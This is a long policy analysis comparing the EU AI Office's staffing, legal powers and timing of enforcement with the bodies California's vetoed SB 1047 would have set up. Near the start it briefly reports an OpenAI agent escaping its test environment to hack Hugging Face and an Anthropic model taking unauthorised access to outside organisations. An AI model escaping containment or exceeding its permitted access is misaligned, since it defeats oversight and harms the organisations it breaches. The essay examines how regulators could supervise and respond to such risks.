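# Enforcement capacity of the EU AI Office compared with the institutions SB 1047 would have created

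## The two laws and the bodies meant to enforce them

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. One chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the companies that provide these models and has had the power to enforce the rules against them since 2 August 2026. SB 1047 was a California bill that dealt only with catastrophic harm from very large and expensive models. The state legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. The AI Office therefore has a four-month enforcement record, while SB 1047 never took effect. The bill's text shows what its enforcers could lawfully have done, but how well they would have done it has to be inferred from the state's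 own cost estimates and from SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier AI in force since January 2026.

Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. Because the term has no fixed boundary, it is hard to use in legislation, and both laws rely on training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. Developers know their compute budget before training begins, when the model's capabilities can't yet be measured. The AI Act also includes a definition based on capability, describing "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

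The case for checking such a model before release is that some harms can't be undone. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), anyone can copy them, and no later order will retrieve the copies. A model that runs only on the developer's servers is easier to switch off, but switching it off doesn't undo an attack it has already helped with. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among the dangers.

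AI models can also cause trouble before they are released. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a rival platform, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these cases.

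### The AI Act and the AI Office

Most of the AI Act has little to do with frontier models. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring, and regulates high-risk uses such as credit scoring and marking exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. National authorities and the Commission share enforcement of these rules, an arrangement that Marcelin (2026) calls hybrid in *Enforcement of the AI Act*. The Commission has exclusive powers to enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, however, and must entrust that work to the AI Office, according to the legal text reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 88*.

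The basic duties are mostly paperwork. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including its evaluation results, and give it to the AI Office on request. The provider must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. A provider that releases its model openly, weights included, is exempt from the first two duties unless the model carries systemic risk.

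As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if it was trained with 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Wherever the provider is based, the rules apply only if it places the model on the market, which means first making it available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an application.

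Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties. *Article 51* of the Act sets the threshold at 10^25 training operations, above which a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model doesn't belong in the category, but the extra duties apply unless the Commission agrees. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a reasoned warning from the scientific panel of independent experts.

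What the extra duties amount to is set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

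A provider can show that it meets these duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, or it can propose other means for the Commission to assess. Article 55 does not require the AI Office's approval before release. The provider does the testing and decides when to launch, and the Office has to find a reason to intervene.

The Office is part of the European Commission, not an independent agency. The Commission's *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) placed it inside the Directorate-General for Communication Networks, Content and Technology, the Commission's digital department, and made it subject to that department's annual management plan. The Office investigates possible infringements, evaluates models and helps to prepare decisions, but the Commission makes the formal decisions. The same document also gives the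 Office the job of supporting the "accelerated development, roll-out and use" of trustworthy AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One is called AI Safety and another Regulation and Compliance, while the other four deal with matters such as robotics, innovation policy and health. Having both jobs will give the Office an incentive to go easy on the industry that a pure enforcer would not have, though it may not act on it.

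The duties began on 2 August 2025 and the enforcement powers a year later, so for that year the AI Office could discuss the duties with providers but not enforce them. Providers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The one-year gap comes from Article 113, which is reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. Article 113 applied the chapter on general-purpose models early but excluded the article on fines. The investigatory powers are in a different chapter, and Simmons & Simmons' *Enforcement of the EU AI Act* points out that Article 113 gave that chapter no early date, so the general date of 2 August 2026 applied.

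### SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) set its compute threshold ten times higher than the EU's. It defined a covered model as one whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer.

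The Commission's guidance instead uses a proportional threshold for fine-tuning, under which whoever modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the EU and California thresholds are nearly the same. For a model trained with ten times as many, California's fixed threshold would have been about a tenth of the EU's.

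Under SB 1047, the original developer would have remained partly responsible for smaller modifications to its model, as "covered model derivatives". Read literally, however, the definition of that term excludes copies fine-tuned for less than $10 million. This is probably a drafting error, but it matters because removing the safeguards from a model with published weights can be cheap.

Everything in the bill turned on critical harm, which had four forms:

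- the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon in a way that results in mass casualties;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carries out the attack or gives precise instructions for it;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a serious crime if a person did them;
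- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk is much wider and covers serious negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole. An EU official can therefore investigate a model that manipulates voters, while a Californian official could generally have acted only if a model could plausibly lead to a disaster.

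Before training a model, the bill required a developer to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down fully, and adopt a safety and security protocol. This was a written plan for testing the model and managing its risks, with a redacted copy for the public and the Attorney General. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Afterwards, it had to undergo yearly audits, submit yearly statements of compliance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. As in the EU, the developer itself judged whether the model could be released, and its first statement of compliance was due within 30 days after release.

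Three parts of the system would have done the enforcing, and they would have started at different times.

SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General, California's chief law officer, sue developers for violations. The bill gave no separate start date for this power, which would probably have begun on 1 January 2025 because California statutes ordinarily take effect on the 1 January after the legislative session. The penalties for actual harm or imminent danger applied only to violations from 1 January 2026, so during 2025 the Attorney General could have sought an injunction but not those penalties.

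SB 1047 would have required developers to hire independent third-party auditors for annual checks starting on 1 January 2026. The nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have been created the same day within the Government Operations Agency (GovOps). GovOps would have written binding rules for auditors, guidance for developers and new compute thresholds, all subject to the Board's approval. The first set was due by 1 January 2027, so auditors in 2026 would have had no firmer standard to follow than what the bill called "best practices for auditors".

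Earlier drafts of the bill, collected in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division within GovOps to review developers' annual certifications, publish summaries of its findings and charge fees to fund itself. The final bill sent developers' statements to the Attorney General and dropped the Division, the only state body that would have had the job of reading them routinely.

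The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August 2024 and the Senate on 29 August, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a test based on size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

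Newsom accepted that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. His veto message did not criticise the bill's enforcement arrangements and mentioned the Board only to describe it, so the veto is poor evidence of whether the enforcers would have been able to do their job. On the same day, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named three academic and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Tino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to help lead work on alternative safeguards.

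### What an enforcer has to do

Suppose a developer is a few weeks from releasing a model that could help someone attack a power grid. To stop the release, an enforcer needs staff who understand such models and a law that applies to this one before it launches. The enforcer also needs the developer's documents and advice from outside experts, who may have noticed something its own staff missed. Someone other than the developer should be able to test the model, and somebody must have the authority to halt the release. These six requirements depend on one another. For example, even an excellent testing team can do little to stop the release if the law applies only from launch day.

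Most of the EU's powers are in Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act. They cover several tasks that closely match the headings in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5*, including handling alerts from the scientific panel, requesting documents, evaluating models and requesting measures from providers. SB 1047 would have divided the same work among the Attorney General, private auditors, a state agency and the courts.

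| Task | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (from the bill's text) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the people | AI Office, inside the Commission | Attorney General's staff, private auditors, GovOps |
| Have the law apply in time | Provider notifies the Commission; the Commission can also designate a model | Developer works out its own compute and cost; GovOps updates the compute thresholds |
| Get the documents | AI Office, under Article 91 | Attorney General, who receives redacted copies and can ask for full ones |
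| Hear from experts | Scientific panel, through qualified alerts under Article 90 | Board of Frontier Models, which approves rules and guidance |
| Test the model | Provider; AI Office can run its own evaluations under Article 92 | Developer; the auditor checks compliance, and no state body has a testing role |
| Stop the release | Commission, under Article 93 | A court, if the Attorney General sues |

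A table like this records only legal power. Enforcement capacity also depends on having the staff, money, skill and equipment to act, and on being willing to. An office can do little with the right to evaluate a model if it has nobody to run the evaluation. Officials with ample power and a good team may still prefer to negotiate, or may come under political pressure to hold back.

Public statements tend to blur the power to enforce a law, the use of that power, and the ability to use it. On 11 September 2026 the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the AI Act "is fully enforced", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing AFP). This was a fair description of the Commission's powers but overstated their use, since the AI Office had sent its first formal requests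 for information only on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Regnier's remarks did not address the Office's ability to enforce the Act. The best single figure on that is its staff of more than 140, of whom over 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where talking isn't enough. The Commission's conduct so far fits that description. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the summer's incidents after judging the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. That is some evidence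 that the Commission is ready to escalate from conversation to formal questions, but weak evidence about whether it would order a large American company to withdraw a product. In November, civil society groups were still urging EU leaders to back full enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, so they evidently don't take it for granted.

The text of SB 1047 shows what enforcement powers California would have had, but little else about enforcement. It provides that the Attorney General "may bring a civil action", which leaves the decision to an elected official with many other responsibilities. The closest evidence of how the Attorney General would have used this power is the office's conduct under SB 53, which imposes lighter duties and does not ban the release of dangerous models.

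## Staff, money and expertise

### The AI Office's headcount

At the end of July 2026, days before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The official said that 38 of them worked in AI Safety and 34 in Regulation and Compliance, the two teams that do most of the enforcing.

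The Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it had just over 125 staff and meant to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. By July 2026 it had added only about 20.

Many press reports give a much smaller number, usually because they count one team. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that would use the new powers (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, told Soares that "only about 35 people" work on enforcement. In September the New York Times put the AI Safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament in June that the unit had over 40. These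 figures would all fit a unit of just under 40 people, allowing for turnover and rounding, though Touzet may have meant the 34 in Regulation and Compliance.

The AI Safety figure of 38 is the most useful for judging whether the Office can examine a frontier model. A formal case also needs lawyers to draft requests and defend decisions, so the combined staff of the two teams is a better measure of the whole enforcement effort. That number is 72 on the official's figures and 71 in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The total of 145 overstates the enforcement effort by a factor of two.

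By coincidence, the Commission has also asked for 38 more posts. These were still only a proposal when McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described them as a team the EU had already rolled out. Soares had reported the day before that the posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

The European Parliament gave that budget final approval in November by 406 votes to 184, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). Reports of the vote don't make clear whether the budget pays for the 38 posts. Parliament won an extra €300 million for areas such as research, transport and civil protection, but the posts wouldn't appear among its additions because the Commission had requested them. More encouragingly, Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions in the two enforcement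 teams by August and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. These are probably the same 38 posts, rounded up. If so, none of the new staff were there for the Office's first four months of enforcement.

### What the staff have to cover

The European Commission expects the Office not only to investigate providers but also to develop tests and benchmarks for general-purpose models, decide which models carry systemic risk, draw up codes of practice, write guidance and help member states apply the Act consistently. Much of this work falls to the same two teams.

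In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus (Regulation 2026/1744), a package of amendments to the AI Act, added supervision of AI systems to the AI Office's duties. Under the Act, a system is a finished product, such as a chatbot, as distinct from the model inside it. The Office now has exclusive authority over systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and over systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. ChatGPT meets both criteria because OpenAI trains the models behind it and the Commission has designated it a very large online search engine. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, national authorities keep some systems that would otherwise have moved to the Office, including those of border control authorities and financial institutions.

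The Commission expected the Office to examine the documentation and training data (and sometimes source code) of products in its remit, follow up serious incidents, deal with complaints and impose penalties. When it proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, the Commission estimated that the Office would need 38 new full-time staff for these extra tasks, plus 15 moved from other work inside the Office. It added that the existing staff were already fully occupied with the AI Act.

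So the 38 posts were meant for supervising products. Even if the Office fills all of them, it may have no more people working on frontier models than before. In practice the two kinds of work will overlap, as the Commission itself argued, because an official who investigates ChatGPT will learn a good deal about the model it runs on. But if the money doesn't arrive, the Omnibus will probably draw staff away from supervising models.

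The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which will bring the heaviest part of the new work, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Chatbots have had to tell users that they are machines since 2 August 2026, and a ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual images has applied since 2 December 2026.

### How many would be enough

The most widely cited staffing target comes from Pour Demain, a think tank. According to Christoph's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Pour Demain found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. That is more than twice the present size of the two enforcement teams and about four times the size of AI Safety. Christoph does not give the calculation behind this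 number, so it is better evidence that informed outsiders think the Office is much too small than that 160 is the right size. Eight think tanks have since asked the Commission for the same number in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech news item.

Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP), had already gone further in December 2024, arguing that the two teams should have at least 200 people, Transformer reports. In a European Business Review article, an MEP made the same demand and based the number on Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff for the team that enforces the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

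The platform law is a reasonable comparison because the Commission enforces it directly against many of the same companies. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but that none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. The team enforcing that law was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on years of experience in competition law. The AI Office also has a newer subject to regulate, so it is unlikely to move faster.

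The case for managing with a small staff is that there are few companies to watch. Touzet told Soares that the Office should focus early on the few providers developing the most capable models, because the first three to six months would set the tone for years. Touzet suggested starting with cyber risks but warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot".

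By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice. If the Office spread its 38 AI Safety staff evenly over them, each company would get 1.4 people. If it concentrated them on the eight large companies Soares names in connection with the Code, each would get nearly five. Six of those eight signed the Code (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI), X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

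Neither figure is the true number of supervised providers. The 27 signatories include companies with no systemic-risk model and leave out companies that have one but didn't sign, while the eight are just the best known. The ratio also counts everyone in the unit as a supervisor, although some manage, write guidance or build tests. It doesn't measure skill, which matters more than headcount in judging whether a developer's safety tests were any good.

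Concentration also creates a political problem, because seven of the eight companies are American. President Trump has already accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it fined Google €890 million under a different law. If the Office follows Touzet's advice, it will appear to be singling out American companies, even if it chooses its targets purely by capability.

The Commission has answered its critics mainly by describing the staff it has. Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce the rules on advanced models. In the June reply, reported by Agence Europe, Virkkunen said that most of the AI Safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also gave support. That expertise is relevant to the summer's hacking incidents but less reassuring about biological weapons, where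 a good security engineer may be no better than a lawyer at judging whether a developer's tests are adequate. Voss was unpersuaded and said in the autumn that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk.

### Pay and hiring

Pay is the obvious obstacle to recruiting AI specialists. Transformer reported that in 2025 the Office advertised salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. That is decent pay for an academic, but technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave the Office little room to offer sought-after candidates more.

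Hiring also takes several months. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, told Transformer that some candidates take other jobs while they wait. Recruits must be EU citizens, and an informal expectation that the staff will reflect the EU's 27 nationalities slows hiring further. Many of the best European researchers have left for the United States or London, and those who remain may not want to live in Brussels.

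For most of the time it was preparing to enforce the Act, the AI Office had no Lead Scientific Adviser, its most senior scientific post. Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty the following autumn, as was that of head of the AI Safety unit. By the start of August 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as scientific adviser.

The Office has still hired some strong people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds during 2024. The AI Safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, a researcher from Oxford and the think tank RAND, and others came from Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. But at least two members of the Office left for the UK institute in 2025.

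The UK AI Security Institute, which studies advanced AI for the British government, is the closest comparison. Transformer reports that it had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. The whole AI Office had about half as many people at the time, and most of them did not work on advanced AI. According to the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, the institute started with £100 million, compared with €46.5 million for the AI Office. These sums are only roughly comparable, because the first was start-up money for a research body and the second pays for an office with six areas of work.

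The British institute has no AI law to enforce, so it doesn't have to answer complaints, write formal decisions or defend them in court, and nearly all its people can study models. But its example suggests that governments can recruit AI specialists. The institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts and pay above normal civil service rates, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, also credits its freedom from much of the usual bureaucracy. The EU could copy at least some of this.

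Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Office fill gaps in its expertise by appointing independent experts, including members of its 60-person scientific panel, to evaluate a model. Christoph doubts this will help much, because the pool of independent evaluators qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's own staff.

### California's Frontier Model Division

The March 2024 version of SB 1047 put the Frontier Model Division, the specialist regulator that the final bill dropped, inside the state's Department of Technology, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). Besides reviewing developers' yearly certifications, it would have:

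- published anonymised reports of safety incidents;
- advised the Attorney General on possible violations;
- issued standards and accredited outside bodies to certify that developers met them;
- run confidential meetings in which developers could compare their methods of managing risk.

In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) proposed placing the Division in GovOps, under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Division would have charged fees, including one for each certification, to cover its reasonable costs. The July text, reproduced in LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), put the fees into a special fund that the Division could spend only after the Legislature had appropriated the money, so legislators could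 have withheld what the industry had paid.

The fees might not have been a heavy burden. If the Division had cost a hypothetical $10 million a year and eight developers had split that equally, each would have paid $1.25 million a year, compared with the bill's $100 million threshold for training costs.

Opponents objected mostly to the Division's power. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047*, written by an opponent of the bill, criticized a "politically-controlled agency with unilateral power to set standards" and the lack of term limits for its board members. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, agreed to drop the Division when the Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill on 15 August. Supporters of the change argued that the Attorney General had always been the enforcer, and that a simpler structure would hold bad actors to account just as well.

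I think the supporters were right about the power to sue and wrong about the capacity to use it.

An Attorney General has to notice a violation before suing over it. The summary in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047* shows that the Attorney General's office would still have received compliance statements and incident reports. But the office would have had no specialist body to advise it on what they meant, and it would have lost the fee income meant to pay for that advice.

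The amendment also did little about political control. The Legislature removed the specialists but kept the politically appointed Board and expanded it from five members to nine.

### What enforcement would have cost California

The Assembly privacy committee noted in its June 2024 analysis that SB 1047 would have a fiscal effect but gave no figure. The appropriations committees, which estimate what bills will cost, produced their analyses in May and early August, according to BillSponsor. The bill still included the Division then, so those analyses covered a different set of institutions from those in the version that reached Newsom. Official estimates for two later bills are a better guide to what the Attorney General's office, formally the state Department of Justice, might have needed.

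The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 put the Department's costs at "likely in the low millions of dollars annually". SB 1047 would probably have cost more to enforce, because its enforcers would have had to argue about whether a model posed an unreasonable risk, which is harder to establish than whether a company published and followed its own safety framework.

The other estimate is for SB 69, a bill to create an AI programme inside the Department. The programme would have designated a team for AI-related legal issues and recruited or trained legal and technical staff with specialised knowledge. The Department expected it to cost $3.8 million in 2025–26 and $7 million in 2026–27, according to the California Legislature's analysis. The programme would have covered all kinds of AI, so only part of the money would have gone on frontier models. Legislators proposed it in 2025, which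 also suggests that the Department had little such expertise a year earlier, when SB 1047 would have made it responsible for enforcement.

The Department's budget per position gives a rough idea of how many people these sums would pay for. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the Legislature on the budget, reports a proposal to give the Department 6,093 positions in 2026–27. Its figures imply a total budget of about $1.3 billion, or roughly $214,000 per position. At that rate, $2–3 million a year, one reading of "low millions", would pay for 9 to 14 people, or between one and two for each of the same eight companies. The AI Office's two enforcement teams have nine per company on the same basis. The $7 million programme would have paid for about 33 people, nearly as many as the AI Safety unit has.

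The California ratio is much less reliable than the other, because its budget comes from a different law and its cost per person is the average for a department that also employs crime analysts and clerks. AI specialists would have cost more than that average, so the budget would have paid for fewer of them. The figure of eight companies with a covered model is also a guess. The ratio leaves out GovOps, for which SB 53 and SB 69 provide no useful estimate, and the private auditors, whom developers would have paid.

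It also understates what the Attorney General could have done in a single big lawsuit, because a department with 6,000 positions can reassign lawyers and hire expert witnesses. The shortage would have mattered more before a lawsuit, when somebody had to read the developers' documents and decide whether there was a case to bring.

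## When each law starts to apply to a model

SB 1047 would have bound developers before they started training a covered model. Lawyers disagree about how early the AI Act applies. On a narrow reading, almost all its duties for general-purpose models begin when the provider places the model on the market. The Commission reads the Act more broadly, so that these duties begin with training. If the narrow reading is right, the AI Office has very little to enforce until a model is released.

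The period in dispute can be long. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary revised in 2026, says that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator, that companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the public ones in early 2026. The legal question predates the summer's incidents. In April 2025, *Applicability of EU's AI rulebook raises string of thorny questions* (Bertuzzi, 2025) listed the development phase among the Act's unresolved problems.

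| Stage | AI Act, narrow reading | AI Act, broad reading | SB 1047 (from the bill's text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Notify the Commission if the model will pass the compute threshold | Same | Adopt a safety protocol, secure the model, be able to shut it down |
| Training and testing | Nothing more | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Follow the protocol, report safety incidents |
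| Internal use | Usually nothing more | Full duties in many cases | Assess the model and add safeguards first; no use if the risk is unreasonable |
| Limited release | Full duties if any customer is in the EU | Same | Same as for internal use, plus yearly statements |
| General release | Full duties if the release includes the EU | Same | Same as for limited release |

### Planning and training

Two provisions support the narrow reading. Article 2(8), reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models themselves if they are used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market.

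Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary on unreleased models, argues that a model still in the lab has no provider, because the EU AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market. It is therefore hard to say who would owe the duties. Huxiu calls this a structural gap, though it accepts that the Act's wording leaves room for argument.

The AI Act's research exclusion applies to companies as much as to universities. Recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, extends it to "product-oriented research, testing and development activity" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

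Other parts of the Act are hard to reconcile with the narrow reading. A provider must notify the Commission "without delay", according to *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), and this duty can begin as soon as the provider learns that its model *will* reach the compute threshold. A company that has budgeted its compute will usually know this before training begins, so the duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to models until release. Article 55 also includes development among the sources of systemic risk that a provider must assess and mitigate.

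The Code of Practice is more explicit. According to Pistillo, its signatories promise to assess systemic risks "along the entire model lifecycle" and to continue developing a model only if they find those risks acceptable. The Commission likewise told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the legal duties for a model run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". (Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training.) Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025) had reported the same position a year earlier, so the view predates the summer's incidents.

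But the Code is voluntary, so it can't settle whether the Act imposes duties during training. If the Act imposes none, a signatory that violates the Code during training has broken a commitment but not the law. Meta has not signed the Code.

A middle position probably fits the text better than either reading. The duties may cover a model's whole life, but all except notification become enforceable only if the model reaches the market. The provider would then have to show that it had managed the risks during development as well. The AI Office could therefore penalise a provider in September, after the model's release, for careless training in March, but could not have intervened in March.

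The California Legislature's final text of SB 1047 would have required developers to meet their first duties "before beginning to initially train a covered model". A developer would have had to secure the model, adopt a safety and security protocol, make senior staff responsible for following it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the Attorney General. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests and the conditions for a full shutdown, including a halt to training. It also had to explain how the tests addressed the possibility that the model could help to create another dangerous model.

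The Attorney General should therefore have learned of a new frontier model before its training began. But the list of duties due before training also includes annual reviews and keeping records for years after release, which nobody can do before training, so a developer might have argued that publication could wait too. That argument would probably have failed, because a company can publish a plan before acting on it.

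The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out computing power. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator of a large computing cluster would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train one, and be able to shut down the resources the customer was using. The AI Act has no equivalent and relies on providers to report their own models.

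California would still have depended on developers' cost forecasts. A company that planned a $90 million training run could have started without a protocol. If it then kept training and passed $100 million, it would have had a covered model but done none of the preparation, and the bill does not specify what should happen next.

### Internal use

Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) defines internal deployment as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it. Internal deployment may last a few weeks or the model's whole life. Researchers worry most about the use of models in AI development, where a model helps build a more capable successor with less and less human involvement.

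SB 1047 covered internal use directly. Its conditions for release, including the ban on unreasonable risk, also applied before a developer used a model "for a purpose not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of it, except to comply with the law. The 30-day deadline for the first statement of compliance could run from such use, even if no customer had access to the model.

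These duties would clearly have applied if a developer's engineers used a new model to write ordinary software. They probably would also have applied if the developer used the model to train its successor, because the exception covers only training and evaluation of the same model. A model that helped to retrain itself would have been a harder case, since the developer could have described this use as training.

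Some of SB 1047's later duties depended on a model's release. The yearly statements applied only to models in commercial or public use. Developers had to keep test records for as long as a model was publicly available, plus five years, a period that would never begin for a model that never left the company. The annual audit had no such limit, so an auditor would at least have checked compliance for internal models too.

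The AI Act reaches internal use by a longer route, if it reaches it at all. The argument that Pistillo finds most persuasive has three steps:

1. A provider puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU.
2. Companies rarely use a bare model internally. They build it into a system, such as a coding agent, that can use tools and act on files.
3. Under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should count as having placed the model on the market.

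The same duties would then apply to an internal model as to one on sale. Otherwise, Pistillo points out, the Act would oddly cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

Under the same recital, the duties do not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A company whose internal model is helping to build its next product could argue that this work is not essential, but it would struggle to make the case. The Commission's guidelines list use in "internal processes" as one example of placing a model on the market.

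Pistillo also considers the simpler argument that any use in the provider's own business counts as placing on the market. That reading would stretch the ordinary meaning of the words and remove most of the difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Whether this includes AI research at a commercial lab depends partly on which other EU law a court uses to interpret it. Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which defines scientific research as small-scale work under controlled conditions and treats product development separately. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour, but not a system that improves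 the company's next product.

The EU's data protection law supports the opposite reading, because it defines scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. If a court borrowed that definition, much of what frontier labs do internally might qualify. The word "sole" still supports Pistillo's reading, because a general-purpose model used for both research and accounting has more than one purpose.

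Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also concludes that the Act may cover models that nobody outside the company can use. Neither author considers this settled. SB 53 is clearer on this point than the AI Act because it expressly requires large frontier developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use. But Huxiu observes that the main disclosure duties in American state laws still start at deployment.

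### Limited and general release

The AI Act sets no minimum number of customers for a model to count as placed on the market. Making a model available on the EU market includes supplying it free of charge in the course of a commercial activity. A provider that gives a handful of European companies early access has therefore probably placed the model on the market, even if it calls the release a preview. Once the model is on the market, the exemption in Article 2(8) no longer applies to it.

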